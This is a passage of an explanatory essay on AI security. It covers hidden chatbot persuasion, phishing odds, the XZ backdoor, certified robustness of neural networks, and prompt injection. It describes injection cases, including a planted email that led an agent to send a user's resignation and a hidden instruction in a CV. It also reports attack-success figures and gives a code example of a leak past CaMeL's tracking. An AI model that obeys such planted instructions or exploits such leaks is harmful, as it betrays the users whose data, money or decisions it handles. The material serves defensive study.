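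All these participants had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot secretly tries to persuade people during everyday use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

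| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden persuasion had a barely detectable effect, partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered a mention. Even among people who did receive the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 for the open conversation.

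Even so, users were slightly more likely than the control group to rate the chatbot as biased and as trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. But suspicion doesn't always protect people. Participants in the open conversation recognised far more clearly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed their views.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot cannot easily change its users' politics without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about security, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and measured average opinion. An attacker can choose whom to target and may need only one employee to do one thing.

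### Comparing people with programs

The analogy works better for large groups than for individuals. A software exploit often works every time on the same version of a program, but people are much less predictable. In the university campaigns, even employees who had clicked on one phishing email clicked on the next only 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between employees, so an attacker gains by finding the more susceptible ones.

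Attackers can also rehearse attacks on software. They can download Firefox, try a million inputs in private and attack only when they have one that works. A fraudster has no exact copy of a particular clerk, but can practise on similar people or on an AI model told to imitate the clerk. The first attempt on the clerk is still a real one, and if it fails, the clerk may be on guard.

Attackers can reuse an attack on many targets, whether software or people, and AI has made this less work against people. An attacker once had to choose between sending one careful message and thousands of crude ones, but can now send thousands of careful ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on emails that AI had researched and written without help. Emails by human experts did equally well, while control emails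 got 12%. Personal details also help. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) rated the most personalised AI-written messages 7.6 points more convincing, out of 100, than the least personalised, and those in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal.

Differences between people limit the damage from any single message. Identical copies of a program all share the same flaws, whereas the most successful email at UC San Diego Health left 69% of its recipients unaffected. But these differences also give an attacker more chances to find somebody who will respond, and many attacks need only one person.

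People and programs differ most in how well they can be patched. One line of code permanently removed the overflow from the sixteen-byte routine, while training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 points. But companies often fail to patch promptly. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and the median full fix took 43 days. A company can also limit what a deceived employee can do. For example, a hardware login key works only with the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake one still can't give it a usable login.

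People also get tired, whereas a length check works as well on the millionth message as on the first. Attackers exploit this fatigue by sending an employee one login request after another until the employee approves one. This tactic appeared in 14% of the social engineering incidents (attacks that deceive or pressure people) in DomainTools' figures.

On the other hand, people can ask for help. Employees in the university study reported 5.6% of the simulated phishing emails. At that rate, if an attacker sends the same message to 100 people who decide independently, there is a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.944¹⁰⁰) that at least one reports it. Warnings between colleagues spread well enough that *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) used a year-long phishing test designed to limit them. A company that discovers a fraud quickly can also go to the police and ask the bank to stop the payment. These remedies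 work better for money than for secrets, because nobody can take back a file that a thief has copied.

### One person or two

Suppose an attacker emails all 1,000 employees of a company and has a 1% chance of fooling each one. That rate is realistic, since Keepnet, which sells phishing tests and contributed data to Verizon's report, cites a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated emails. On average, the attacker will fool ten people. If the employees decide independently, the chance that all of them resist is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If fooling one employee is enough to let the attacker in, then reading (c), that every deployed system has an exploitable vulnerability, is true of this company for practical purposes.

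The company can change its rules so that one is not enough. If every large payment needs two approvers, and the attacker fools each of them 1% of the time, independently, both will make the mistake in 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in 10,000. People often make the same mistakes, though, and then the protection is much weaker:

| How the two approvers' mistakes are related | Both approve a fraud |
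|---|---|
| They decide independently | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2% of messages are so convincing that they fool each approver 30% of the time, and the rest fool each 0.41% of the time | 1 in 550 |
| Half the time, the second approver signs whatever the first has signed | 1 in 200 |
| The attacker sends only the convincing messages | 1 in 11 |

In each of the first three rows, the first approver makes a mistake about 1% of the time, so a company that measured its employees one by one would not notice the difference between them. In the second row, the convincing messages cause almost all the double failures, because 0.02 × 0.3² is 0.0018, while the other messages add less than 0.00002. If nobody raises the alarm, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in the first row and an 84% chance in the second.

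The emails at UC San Diego Health give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The average failure rate across the ten emails, weighted equally, was 12.6%, so two employees would both fail 1.6% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If both receive the same email and otherwise decide independently, they would both fail 2.5% of the time. An attacker who knew that the vacation email worked best and sent only that one would fool both 9.5% of the time.

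A second approver therefore helps most when their information comes from a different source. If both approvers read the same forged invoice, they can make the same mistake. But if the second phones the supplier on a number already on file, without knowing what the first decided, the attacker has to deceive them separately. Independent proof checkers can also make the same mistake, as when Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof.

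### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024 an attacker nearly gained access to many Linux computers by deceiving people. Most versions of Linux include a set of compression tools called XZ Utils. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it almost alone for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful improvements. The following year, several accounts with almost no other history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept another maintainer. Collin had explained that long-term mental health problems limited his time. Jia Tan gained permission to change the code and later to publish new versions.

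In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into any computer that used it:

1. Jia Tan hid machine code inside files that appeared to be test data for the compression tools.
2. An extra instruction extracted this code and added it to the finished library. The instruction was in the package that Linux distributors downloaded, but not in the public source code that other programmers were likely to read.
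3. On some Linux systems, OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, loads the XZ library indirectly. The hidden code then replaced one of the functions that OpenSSH uses to check login keys.
4. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands on the computer without logging in.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major forms of Linux, but not their stable releases.

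The deception lacked the convenience of a software exploit. It took more than two years, depended on one man's circumstances, and gave the attacker no chance to rehearse. But it produced an exploit that would have worked repeatedly and silently on every affected computer. An attacker can therefore accept these disadvantages if one successful deception gives control over software that many others install.

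Proving the original source code of XZ and OpenSSH correct would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker did not need a mistake in either. A proof about the compiled programs, like the one for seL4's binary, could have exposed the replaced function. But users would have had to insist on that proof and check it against a specification they trusted, because a dishonest maintainer can publish an unproved version or weaken the specification. Someone else could also have built XZ from the public source code, under the same conditions as the distributors, and found that the result differed from theirs.

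## Can a neural network be proved safe from hostile inputs?

A neural network runs as a program, but nobody can write down how it should respond to every possible input, just as nobody can for a clerk answering messages. Its code is short and mostly multiplies and adds. Its behavior depends on its weights, up to billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs look right on a large set of examples. No programmer chose these numbers, and nobody can identify which ones the network uses to recognize a cat.

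Formal verification could prove that a neural network's code does exactly the arithmetic its weights specify and never writes outside its memory. But the same could be proved of a network that mistakes cats for dogs. Proving that a network doesn't make this mistake would require a definition of which pictures show cats, and people train networks because they can't write such a definition.

A few networks are specified precisely enough for researchers to prove something useful about them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each had 300 neurons (units that combine several numbers into one) and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One rule required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a fixed limit if the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The inputs are a few physical quantities,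 so engineers can state such a rule exactly. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values, and no simple rule about them separates cats from dogs. For pictures, researchers therefore usually try to prove only that a small change to the input never changes the answer.

### Why small changes can have large effects

Two research groups discovered independently in 2013 that trained networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples, such as the slightly altered cat pictures described earlier.

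Much of the effect comes from many small changes adding up. Suppose a network multiplies each of the 150,528 values by 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. An attacker changes every value by one brightness step, 1/255 of the full range, always in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Changes of the same size in random directions would be no less visible, but most would cancel, and the total would typically move by only 0.015. The attacker's change therefore has almost 400 times the effect.

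*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial changes as easy to compute but unlikely to occur by chance. Testing a network on pictures with random noise therefore reveals little about how it would handle pictures altered by an attacker, just as years of fuzzing reveal little about logic bugs.

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. This makes attacks harder but does not guarantee safety, because developers can only train against the attacks they find. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers show that a new defence stops the known attacks, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it.

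### Following a range through two neurons

A proof has to cover every small change at once. One way is to replace each input with a range of values and calculate which outputs are possible. Consider a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two neurons, *a* and *b*:

- *a* = max(0, *x* + *y*)
- *b* = max(0, *x* − *y*)
- score = 2*a* − *b* − 1

The network answers "cat" if the score is positive. With *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.4, the score is 0.8. The table shows what happens if an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1 or 0.15.

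| | No change | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| *y* | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| *a* | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 1.6 |

For changes up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Since the score stays positive, this proves that none of the infinitely many possible changes within that limit can alter the answer.

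For changes up to 0.15, the calculated range includes negative scores, so the proof fails, even though no such change can make the score negative. The calculation combined the lowest *a*, which needs *x* = 0.45, with the highest *b*, which needs *x* = 0.75, and *x* can't have both values at once. Considering two cases separately gives the exact result. If *x* is at least *y*, the score is *x* + 3*y* − 1, which is at least 0.2. If *x* is less than *y*, then *b* is zero and the score is 2(*x* + *y*) − 1, which is always above 0.8.

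An exact check like this can need two cases for every neuron that might be either zero or positive. With 50 such neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a thousand trillion. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an exact check in principle, because a network of this kind always finishes after a fixed number of steps. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Practical tools for large networks therefore use approximate ranges, and the errors tend to grow with each layer.

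Another approach is to build the network so that its scores can't change quickly. If moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the scores by more than *L* × *d*, mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant of the network. Here distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The answer then can't change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × *L*).

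With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and *L* = 1, this distance is 0.99. An ordinary network has a much larger constant, or at least nobody can prove otherwise. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on the network's constant. For ten layers that could each double a distance, the limit is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which shrinks the guaranteed distance to about 0.001. Designers therefore give every layer a constant of 1. They can then calculate the guarantee for each picture from its scores, without running a separate checker.

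### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any knowledge of how the network works inside. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, and runs the network on each copy. It then returns the most frequent answer.

Call the standard deviation of the noise σ. Let *p*A be the probability that the network gives the leading answer to a noisy copy, and *p*B the probability of the second most likely answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the most likely answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

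*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations above the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. If σ = 0.5, the network answers "cat" for 99% of noisy copies and "dog" for the other 1%, then

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16.

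The theorem works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by 0.5, which is one standard deviation of the noise. The old and new clouds still overlap so much that no network's votes could differ greatly between them. In the worst case, "cat" drops from 2.326 to 1.326 standard deviations on the normal curve, which lowers its share of the votes from 99% to 90.8%, and "dog" rises to 9.2%. The two answers could tie at 50% only if the attacker moved the picture by about 1.16.

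The program can only estimate the probabilities by voting, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the defender accepts a chance of one in 1,000. If the network labels all of 100 noisy copies "cat", the defender can conclude only that *p*A is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is 1.9. Running the network a thousand times as often increases the radius only about two and a half times, which is one reason the method is slow.

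### What researchers have certified so far

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the network's answer is both correct and provably stable up to a given distance. The measure includes correctness because a network that answered "cat" to every picture would be perfectly stable. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

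Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5, when no other certified method worked on ImageNet. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by adding a second network to remove the noise before the first one classified the picture. For the other 29% of pictures, the answer was wrong or they could not certify it.

Until recently, most networks with a limited Lipschitz constant had no more than 32 million weights, and larger ones brought little improvement. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with 1 to 2 billion weights and found that accuracy kept rising with size. Their design relies on rotations, which never increase the distance between two inputs. On ImageNet, their networks' certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this kind at a distance of 1, and about 3% higher at a distance of 0.14.

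These networks have billions of weights, about as many as small language models, but they only sort pictures into categories. Language models depend on attention, an operation that lets each word affect how the model processes the others. Brau and colleagues identify attention as the only standard layer without a Lipschitz constant, and Hu and colleagues avoided it for a similar reason. Smoothing doesn't depend on a network's internal structure, but it adds numerical noise, which makes sense for brightness values but not for words.

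### What a small distance leaves out

A certificate shows only that an answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about a picture stays wrong about every picture nearby. Each certificate also covers only one picture and the pictures near it, whereas the theorem about the sixteen-byte routine covered every message in advance.

The distances are also far smaller than the changes people routinely make to pictures. The table gives examples for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

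| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Certified radius in the smoothing example | 1.16 |
| One brightness step (1/255) in every value | 1.5 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| A sticker on 1% of the picture that changes each value there by 0.5 | 19 |
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 39 |

A guarantee of 1.16 doesn't cover an attacker who turns a single black pixel white. A sticker on a road sign is far outside it, although a driver would still recognise the sign. Conversely, two images a small distance apart can mean different things to people. A few altered pixels could turn a 3 into an 8 on a low-resolution scan of a cheque, and a network that gave the same answer to both would be wrong about one of them.

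Text is harder still, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how much two messages differ. Adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning unchanged. An attacker emailing an AI assistant also has no reason to start from a harmless email and change it slightly.

Distance is therefore a stand-in that researchers chose because they can calculate it. The problem is again a missing specification. The proofs are correct, but they establish a much weaker property than "nobody can mislead this network". They are most useful where physics limits what an attacker can change, such as a sensor whose readings can be off by only a known amount.

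### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some researchers have tried to prove the opposite, that no network can be safe. In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues argued this for images, using the geometry of spaces with many dimensions.

A simple classifier shows how a tiny change to an input can reverse the answer. Suppose each picture consists of 150,528 random values between 0 and 1, and the classifier answers "light" if the values add up to more than half of the maximum and "dark" otherwise. The total has a standard deviation of 112, so it is rarely more than a few hundred from the dividing line. An attacker who shifts every value by 1/388 in the same direction changes the total by 388, which is enough to reverse the answer for more than 99.9% of random pictures. The altered picture is a Euclidean distance of only 1 from the original, while two random pictures are typically 158 apart.

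No classifier can do much better on these pictures, however it is trained. If a classifier gives a particular answer to at most half of the possible pictures, the geometry of the cube guarantees that at least 99.4% of random pictures either get a different answer or are within a distance of 1 of one that does.

However, the theorem assumes that the pictures in a category are spread widely over the space of possible pictures. Random pictures look like television static, and photographs of cats make up a tiny part of the space. The more tightly a category is packed, the weaker the theorem becomes. If each value in a cat picture could use only half of its range, the pictures would be 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ times as densely packed. The theorem would then guarantee an adversarial example only at distances above about 180, which is more than the usual distance between two random pictures. Real photographs are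 far more constrained than that, so the theorem does not show that a good cat detector is impossible.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier gives one of its normal answers to every picture. A real system can refuse to answer when a picture looks strange, and an attacker may gain much less from a refusal than from a wrong answer. In addition, the theorem shows only that a misleading picture exists, not that anyone can find it with a reasonable amount of computing. In practice, attackers have found such pictures easily for most networks, so defenders can't currently rely on the search being too hard.

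### The argument about prompts

Yotam Wolf and colleagues made a comparable argument about language models in 2023. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can make the bad part very rare, but they argue that as long as it remains, some prompt (the text given to the model) will bring it out.

The argument uses Bayes' rule for updating odds. Suppose the bad part starts with a share of one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by ten. The odds are even after six sentences and 100 to 1 after eight, at which point the model behaves badly about 99% of the time. If further training makes the bad part a million times rarer, the attacker needs only six more sentences.

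The argument explains why making bad behaviour rare in ordinary use gives weak protection against someone who chooses the prompt. But it depends on several assumptions:

- **The bad part exists and stands out.** Models give almost every piece of text some tiny probability, but it doesn't follow that they contain a consistent bad part that an attacker can strengthen sentence by sentence. Training might remove such a part instead of making it rarer.
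- **The model weighs evidence in this way throughout.** A model could instead become more cautious as a conversation grows more suspicious.
- **The attacker can write as much as necessary.** A service can limit the length of a conversation or end it early. When the attacker controls only one document among many, the rest of the text can also push the odds back.
- **Nothing checks the output.** If an ordinary program refuses every payment to an unknown account, the probability of such a payment is zero whatever the model writes.

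Designers can build real systems that avoid the last two assumptions, and experiments are needed to test whether a particular model satisfies the first two. So neither impossibility argument proves that every AI system is exploitable, just as Rice's theorem doesn't prove that every program is. But language models have no proven protection comparable to the length check in the sixteen-byte routine.

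### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an AI model reads, and the model obeys them as if its user had written them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls it dangerous to think of prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, as many security specialists do.

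SQL injection happens when a program builds a database command by pasting in text from a user. Suppose a school's program looks up a pupil called O'Brien:

```sql
SELECT grade FROM pupils WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe in the name as the end of the text and reads "Brien" as part of the command. Here the result is only an error, but an attacker could enter a "name" that includes real commands. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query:

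```sql
SELECT grade FROM pupils WHERE name = ?
```

The program sends the name separately from the command, which the database has already parsed, so no name can change what the command means. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. Developers can mark which parts are data and train the model to give them less authority, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data. Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword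 them endlessly.

His argument is about how current models work, and a future design might process instructions and data through separate channels. Even then, a database never needs to treat a pupil's name as a command, but people often want an assistant to follow directions it finds in a document, such as the steps in a manual or a colleague's request to move a meeting. A perfect separation would stop the attack but would also prevent much of this useful work. Which directions the assistant should follow depends on what the user would want, and nobody has written that down.

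David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a misled model can do, or not to use a model where the remaining risk is too high. The next section examines designs that limit this damage.

### Do the companies expect to eliminate it?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

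OpenAI attacks its own agent with a language model trained to write prompt injections and rewarded when they work. The model can test an attack on a simulated copy of the agent and use the agent's reasoning to improve the attack before launching it. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage over them. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks this process had found.

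This is a much faster form of adversarial training but, like other forms, it covers only the attacks the search finds. It should still help as long as OpenAI searches better than real attackers do.

No attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. This is good news, but like a fuzzer finding no crash, it doesn't prove that no attack can work. After the model's release, The Decoder cited the result and suggested in a headline that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers.

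### How often attacks succeed

Measured success rates for attacks have fallen sharply. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported that two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded in a similar test in September.

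The February figures also show that attempts are not independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 98% of cases after 20 attempts. Some scenarios were easy to break, while others withstood all 200 attempts. An attacker therefore gains more by finding a weak scenario than by repeating an attack in a strong one.

OpenAI's test results depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent was processing. OpenAI describes its later model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than Sol.

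The security company Gray Swan compares different companies' models using 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The test covers 37 scenarios where a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success against Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran with its standard filters for dangerous requests, while the others may or may not have had extra protection.

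Such scores go out of date quickly. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on an earlier version of this test and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new attacks and Anthropic changed how it ran the model. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the rate above 90% for most.

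Anthropic's September results include an even clearer example. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that learns from its failures, then a stronger version with longer and more varied training. Both attacked the same models in the same 40 coding scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. A probe is an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

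| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from under 3% in the second column to over 90% in the third, although the model was the same. The lower rate mainly reflected a weaker attacker. The stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with probes.

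Anthropic considers this test far harsher than real conditions. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated failures could expose them. This is a fair reason not to treat 57% as a forecast. But anyone can subscribe to a public model and rehearse on it in private, which a fraudster can't do with a particular clerk. An attack that works can then reach many victims. Anthropic notes that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes could mislead every agent that summarises it.

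Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 scenarios, with ten attack attempts at each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded with both the probes and a filter that blocks dangerous actions. People developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the safeguards, so the absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than a similar result against the stronger coding attacker would be.

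The coding test also exposed a weakness in a safeguard around Fable 5.1, which sent attackers to an older model that was easier to deceive. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to the older model, Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly succeeded. Fable 5.1 may be much harder to mislead, or the filter may have diverted the most effective attacks before they reached it.

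## Can the system around a model be secured when the model is not?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will ignore hostile instructions, so security engineers assume that it will sometimes obey them and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. These limits matter most for agents, which are models that can use tools to read files, send emails or make payments, and so can do more harm than a chatbot that only writes text. For example, a misled agent can send a company's secrets to a stranger.

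Engineers rely on two old principles, least privilege and isolation. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, an assistant that summarises emails needs to read them but not send them. Isolation means running a program where it cannot reach anything else of value, such as in its own partition on the seL4 kernel. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an agent becomes dangerous to private data when it can read that data, read text from strangers, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents a stranger's text from making the agent leak the data.

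Many useful tasks need all three abilities, so the system has to judge each action separately. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) likens such designs to a reference monitor, a gate that checks requests against a policy. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. A short program with fixed rules can meet the last condition, but a language model cannot.

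### One request in CaMeL

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also describes. A privileged model plans the task and chooses the tools without ever reading untrusted data. That data goes to a quarantined model, which cannot use tools.

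Suppose a user writes, "Send budget.pdf to the address in Anna's latest email." The privileged model sees only this sentence and turns it into a program like this:

```python
email = latest_email(sender="Anna")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does this give?", email)
file = get_file("budget.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from:

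1. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
3. It fetches the file and records who may read it.
4. Before sending, it checks a policy. In this example, a file may go to an address that the user typed, or to anyone who already has access to the file. For any other address, the interpreter asks the user first.

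Now suppose an attacker forged Anna's email and hid an instruction in it. The table shows which instructions could succeed.

| Hidden instruction | Ordinary agent | Two models, no policy | Two models and the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every email | Could work | Fails | Fails |
| Send the salary file instead | Could work | Fails | Fails |
| Send the budget to the attacker | Could work | Could work | Fails unless the user approves |
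| Send the budget to the wrong colleague, who already has access | Could work | Could work | Could work |

The first two instructions fail because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, and the program contains no such steps. The email can supply only the value of `address`, just as a pupil's name can fill only one gap in a parameterised database query. But a false address can do harm by itself, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy.

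### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

AgentDojo, a standard test for such defences, has 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks and similar settings, and 629 test cases that include an attack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 84% of the tasks without CaMeL and 77% with it. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The agent read and wrote almost three times as much text with CaMeL than without it, which makes it more expensive to run.

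Strict policies can reduce an agent's usefulness much more. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. This is probably because people often want an agent to pay an account named in a bill, and that account number is untrusted for the same reason as the address in Anna's email. Keeping untrusted material in a separate conversation also makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

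CaMeL controls actions and doesn't try to stop attacks that work through text alone. If a document contains false sales figures, the agent may repeat them in a summary and the user may act on them. The labels can also be wrong from the start. When a user pastes text from a website into a request, the system treats that text as the user's own, even if an attacker wrote it.

Some tasks require untrusted text to decide what happens. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding the meeting to the calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such an action, but people who see many requests start to approve them out of habit. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a general account of which ones can be made secure.

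CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Its creators demonstrated two side channels themselves, and Garby and colleagues describe a subtle leak that computer scientists have known about for decades. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a customer's balance is above a threshold:

```python
low = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, body="rich")
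```

The interpreter labels a variable secret if the program changes it inside a test that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, the program sets `low` to false, and the interpreter labels `low` secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and never gets a label. Because `rich` has no label, the interpreter allows the last test to send the email. When the balance is low, the program sends no email, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is high by whether an email arrives. An attacker would still have to get the privileged model to write such a program, but the tracking is supposed to stop the leak even then.

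The ordinary Python code around the interpreter creates another leak because it reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. One such fact is rarely serious, but repeated runs can reveal the whole secret. For example, 54 runs would be enough to reveal a 16-digit card number, since it has 10¹⁶ possible values and 2⁵⁴ is larger than that.

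### Newer designs

Garby and colleagues close these gaps with a small programming language for agents, in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean that secrets can affect a program's public output only through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. A related theorem holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted input. As far as they know, theirs is the first software for running AI agents with machine-checked security theorems about the actual program that calls the model.

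Their agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks are consistent with the theorems, which guarantee that the system tracks labels correctly but not that the policy forbids every harmful action. The language also lets programmers declare untrusted data trustworthy, but they have to do this explicitly, which lets a reviewer find and examine every exception.

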